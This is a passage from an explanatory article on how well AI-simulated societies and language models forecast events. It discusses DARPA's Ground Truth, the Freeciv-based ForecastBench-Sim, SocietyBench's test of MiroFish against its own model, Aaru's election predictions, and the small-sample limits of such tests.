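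A tester can find that many questions if the forecasts cover days or weeks. Testers can frequently check short-range forecasts even from simulations of a whole online community. *Massive multi-agent data-driven simulations of the github ecosystem* describes a contest run by DARPA, the American military's research agency, in which teams received 30 months of records from the programming site GitHub and used simulated users to predict activity in the following months.

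Forecasts ten years ahead are another matter, because there have been only about seven separate decades since 1950. Starting a new forecast every year doesn't help much, since 1990–2000 and 1991–2001 share nine years. With seven independent cases, the smallest improvement the same test could reliably detect is:

(1.96 + 0.84) × 0.2 ÷ √7 ≈ 0.21

That is most of the difference between the Brier score of 0.25 earned by always forecasting 50% and a perfect score of 0. The tester could ask hundreds of questions about each decade, but a war or a depression would change many of the answers together. Language models' training data also covers all seven decades. A test of ten-year forecasts that avoids this problem by starting now won't finish until 2036, and it will cover only one decade.

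### Made-up societies with known rules

Testers can make up for the shortage of historical cases by using simulated ones. DARPA's *Ground Truth* programme used simulated societies with built-in rules to test the accuracy of social science methods. Four teams built the societies, which simulated city life, hurricanes, financial governance and conflict between countries. Two research teams who didn't know the rules could then collect data and run experiments inside them.

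Over three rounds, the researchers had to work out what caused what, predict later events, and recommend actions that would achieve a stated goal. The table gives the lowest and highest scores across teams, societies and rounds. It omits predictions and recommendations for the conflict simulation because a technical problem prevented scoring.

| Task | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the real causal links that the team found | 0% | 27% |
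| Share of the team's proposed links that were real | 0% | 43% |
| Predictions within an acceptable range | 4% | 75% |
| Recommendations within an acceptable range | 25% | 100% |

Even the best attempt missed nearly three-quarters of the causal links, although the simulated societies were much simpler than any real one and allowed experiments that nobody could run on real people. Statistical analysis found no sign that collecting more data improved the predictions. When predicting, the teams relied mostly on patterns in the data rather than on their causal findings. Graziul, Belikov and colleagues (2022), who formed one of the two teams, write in *Does big data serve policy?* that the experiment revealed the limits of today's quantitative social science.

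Someone building a simulated electorate faces the same task with a harder subject, because they have to find a source for its rules. Language models may supply some of the rules from their training data, a source the researchers in this programme couldn't rely on. Recommendations scored higher, but this isn't evidence in favour of what-if simulation, because the questions and acceptable ranges differed too much between tasks for the scores to be comparable.

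*ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) tests AI forecasters on Freeciv, a strategy game in which computer-controlled civilisations build cities, make discoveries and fight wars. A language model reads a report on the first 60 turns and answers questions about later ones. For example, it gives the probability that Komi, a civilisation with 19 cities at turn 60, will have more than 25 at turn 240. The software then continues the game and scores the answer. Eleven game worlds provided 4,655 yes-or-no questions, although questions about the same world aren't independent.

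The game also makes conditional forecasts easy to score. Lee and colleagues can copy a saved game, add 500 gold to one civilisation's treasury in the copy, and continue both versions, which nobody can do with a real debate. They have tried only two such changes so far, the extra gold and a switch of government.

Nine models had average Brier scores between 0.220 and 0.313, so some did worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50% to every question. Their combined average was 0.205 for events 30 turns ahead, 0.287 at 150 turns and 0.264 at 210. They were also much too confident about distant events. If a model's estimates were well calibrated, a civilisation's treasury would fall below its 10th-percentile estimate one time in ten, but in a related analysis it did so about half the time at the longest ranges.

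Models that were good at forecasting Freeciv games tended to do well on ForecastBench, a benchmark of real-world questions, but the correlation across 30 models was only 0.43. Lee and colleagues warn that the game's players follow fixed rules, so skill at forecasting them may not carry over to opponents who adapt as people do. The Freeciv benchmark also doesn't test whether simulating people improves forecasts about the real world, since its questions are about the simulated one.

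### MiroFish against its own language model

MiroFish, an open-source prediction engine, turns the people and organisations in news reports and other documents into agents with personalities and memories. The agents post and reply to one another on a simulated social network, and a language model writes a report on the outcome.

*The Simulation of Democracy* (Mio, 2026) used MiroFish to simulate how voters responded to the campaign in Hungary's parliamentary election. Only 45 agents represented the whole electorate, each standing for a type of voter with its own beliefs, living conditions and sources of news. Over 100 rounds, the agents took 1,965 actions, or about 44 each.

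MiroFish runs on OASIS, a platform for simulating social media with up to a million agents. When OASIS's creators repeated a study of how early likes and dislikes influence later ones, the agents conformed to earlier reactions more than people had, according to Larooij and Törnberg. A forecast from such agents could exaggerate whichever opinion got attention first.

*SocietyBench*, published in August 2026, compares MiroFish with the language model that writes its agents' decisions. It uses five real events: a harassment dispute at a Chinese university library, a conflict between the United States and Iran, the American ruling on TikTok, a crisis at the computer maker Super Micro, and Trump's tariffs. Each event has 25 prediction points. At each point, the forecaster sees a timeline of news and public opinion up to a certain date, then gives probabilities for later developments and guesses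 when some of them will happen.

To prevent contamination, software replaces every name and shifts all of an event's dates by the same amount, up to 180 days. Three language models then try to identify the real event. If any of them names it confidently, the disguise must be improved or the event dropped. The disguise seems to hinder forecasters only slightly, since restoring the real names and dates raised the probability scores by just one point on average.

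The overall score averages a score for probabilities and a score for dates. On each, a perfect forecaster would get 100 and one with no skill would get about 50.

| System | Probabilities | Dates | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, asked directly | 75.3 | 74.6 | 75.0 |
| Doubao, asked directly | 64.3 | 62.6 | 63.4 |
| MiroFish, using Doubao | 63.7 | 62.4 | 63.1 |
| Planning before answering, using Doubao | 62.0 | 62.3 | 62.1 |
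| Debate between copies of Doubao | 58.5 | 62.5 | 60.5 |

MiroFish, which simulates people, did no better than asking Doubao, a model from the Chinese company ByteDance, for its forecast. It scored slightly lower on four of the five events and practically the same on the fifth. Switching to GPT-5.5 without simulating people raised the score by more than 11 points.

One explanation is that the simulation added no new information. Doubao made both the direct forecasts and the agents' decisions, so if it misjudged how the public would react to a tariff, its agents probably did too. Simulation could still help if working through a chain of reactions revealed something the model would otherwise overlook, but there is no sign of that in these scores.

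The result is hardly decisive. Five events are very few, and the questions about each one are related. If their errors have a correlation of just 0.1, the benchmark's 25,364 probability questions are worth only as much as:

25,364 ÷ [1 + (5,073 − 1) × 0.1] ≈ 50 independent questions

The average number of questions per event is 5,073. A sample of 50 is far below the 780 needed to detect a modest improvement, so MiroFish could be somewhat better or worse than Doubao without the test showing it.

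The probability score is also unusual in that it rewards overconfidence, because it uses the plain difference between forecast and outcome instead of the square of that difference. If an event has a 70% chance, a forecaster who says 70% can expect 58 points, but one who claims certainty can expect 70. The benchmark's creators found the same ranking of models when they used the Brier score, but a gap as small as MiroFish's might disappear under a different scoring rule.

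The test used only one base model, which was weaker than GPT-5.5, and a stronger model might write better agents. The disguise may also have handicapped MiroFish in particular, because an agent standing in for a renamed official can't draw on what the model has read about the real one. The forecasts covered weeks to months, so the test didn't measure how well simulations forecast years ahead. Still, anyone who claims that a simulated society improves forecasts should be able to show that it outperforms its own language model, and MiroFish did not do so in this test.

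### Election forecasts published in advance

A forecast published before the event cannot benefit from hindsight. The best-known forecasts of this kind made with simulated voters come from Aaru, an American start-up. In 2024 it used census and other data to create thousands of agents with hundreds of personality traits each, gave them the kind of news such people might read, and asked how they would vote, according to Semafor's *An AI polling startup makes its predictions for the 2024 US election* (2024).

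Semafor's *No people, no problem* reports that Aaru predicted one election to within 371 votes. But Semafor's *AI polling company defends wrong predictions on the US election* (2024) reports that Aaru later wrongly forecast a narrow win for Harris in the presidential election, and that most of the predictions it made for Semafor were wrong. Aaru co-founder Cameron Fink replied that a forecast of 53–47 isn't significantly different from 48–52.

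Fink has a point, but by the same reasoning, the earlier success is weak evidence too. A close match in one election could be luck, and a company is more likely to publicise its hits than its misses.

Campaigns already use these simulations despite their short track record. Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026) reports that Republican campaigns used Aaru in 2026 to poll simulated voters and test advertisements, and also used MiroFish. Republicans who had tried Aaru praised its picture of local voters and said it was much faster and cheaper than ordinary polling. Those are good reasons to test slogans with it, but they don't show that it forecasts well.

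Aaru has since added data such as credit-card purchases and food-delivery orders. Another co-founder, Ned Koh, urges clients to question the results and tells them, "Do not trust our model" (Roytburg, 2026, *A 21-year-old cofounder’s sales pitch to clients*). Aaru doesn't seem to have published a forecast of the November 2026 midterm elections that outsiders could score.

### Forecasts by language models alone

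Some public midterm forecasts used language models without simulating voters. Rational Ground's *The AIs Have Started Calling Races. Here's What They Said* describes an experiment in which a newsletter had Claude and ChatGPT write scenes of a television presenter announcing the winner of a race. The newsletter chose this format because an earlier study had found that ChatGPT predicted better when telling a story than when asked directly. It collected thousands of scenes a day for 123 races and counted the winners.

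In the Texas Senate race, scenes from models given only the candidates and the date mostly had the Republican Ken Paxton winning. When models were also given the latest polls and fundraising figures, all 24 clear scenes had the Democrat James Talarico winning. Talarico won in a Democratic landslide that many polls had predicted, according to CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway*.

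The polls corrected the models' assumption that Texas would vote as it usually does, but the scenes were probably too unanimous. All of them had Talarico winning, which earned a perfect Brier score of 0. The newsletter's own statistical model gave him a 65% chance and scored 0.12. If Paxton had won, the scenes would have scored 1 and the statistical model 0.42. A simulated electorate could also be too unanimous if its agents all favoured the most plausible ending.

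Li and colleagues ran a larger test, giving six models 3,000 questions from Polymarket without news or the ability to search. On questions resolved after June 2025, four Claude models scored between 0.183 and 0.192. Always forecasting the overall frequency of "yes" would have scored about 0.216, so the models did better by 0.024 to 0.033, a small but statistically significant amount. The newer Claude versions were no better than the older ones.

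That is a low estimate of what direct forecasting can do. Reading recent evidence usually improves forecasts, as HINDCAST found, and so does training on resolved questions, as with AlphaBet. Li and colleagues cite earlier comparisons in which superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, outperformed the best language models. The gap may have nearly closed since then. Free Systems' *An agentic experiment in Texas*, written before the midterms, describes the leading models as closely competing with the best human forecasters, but it gives no scores.
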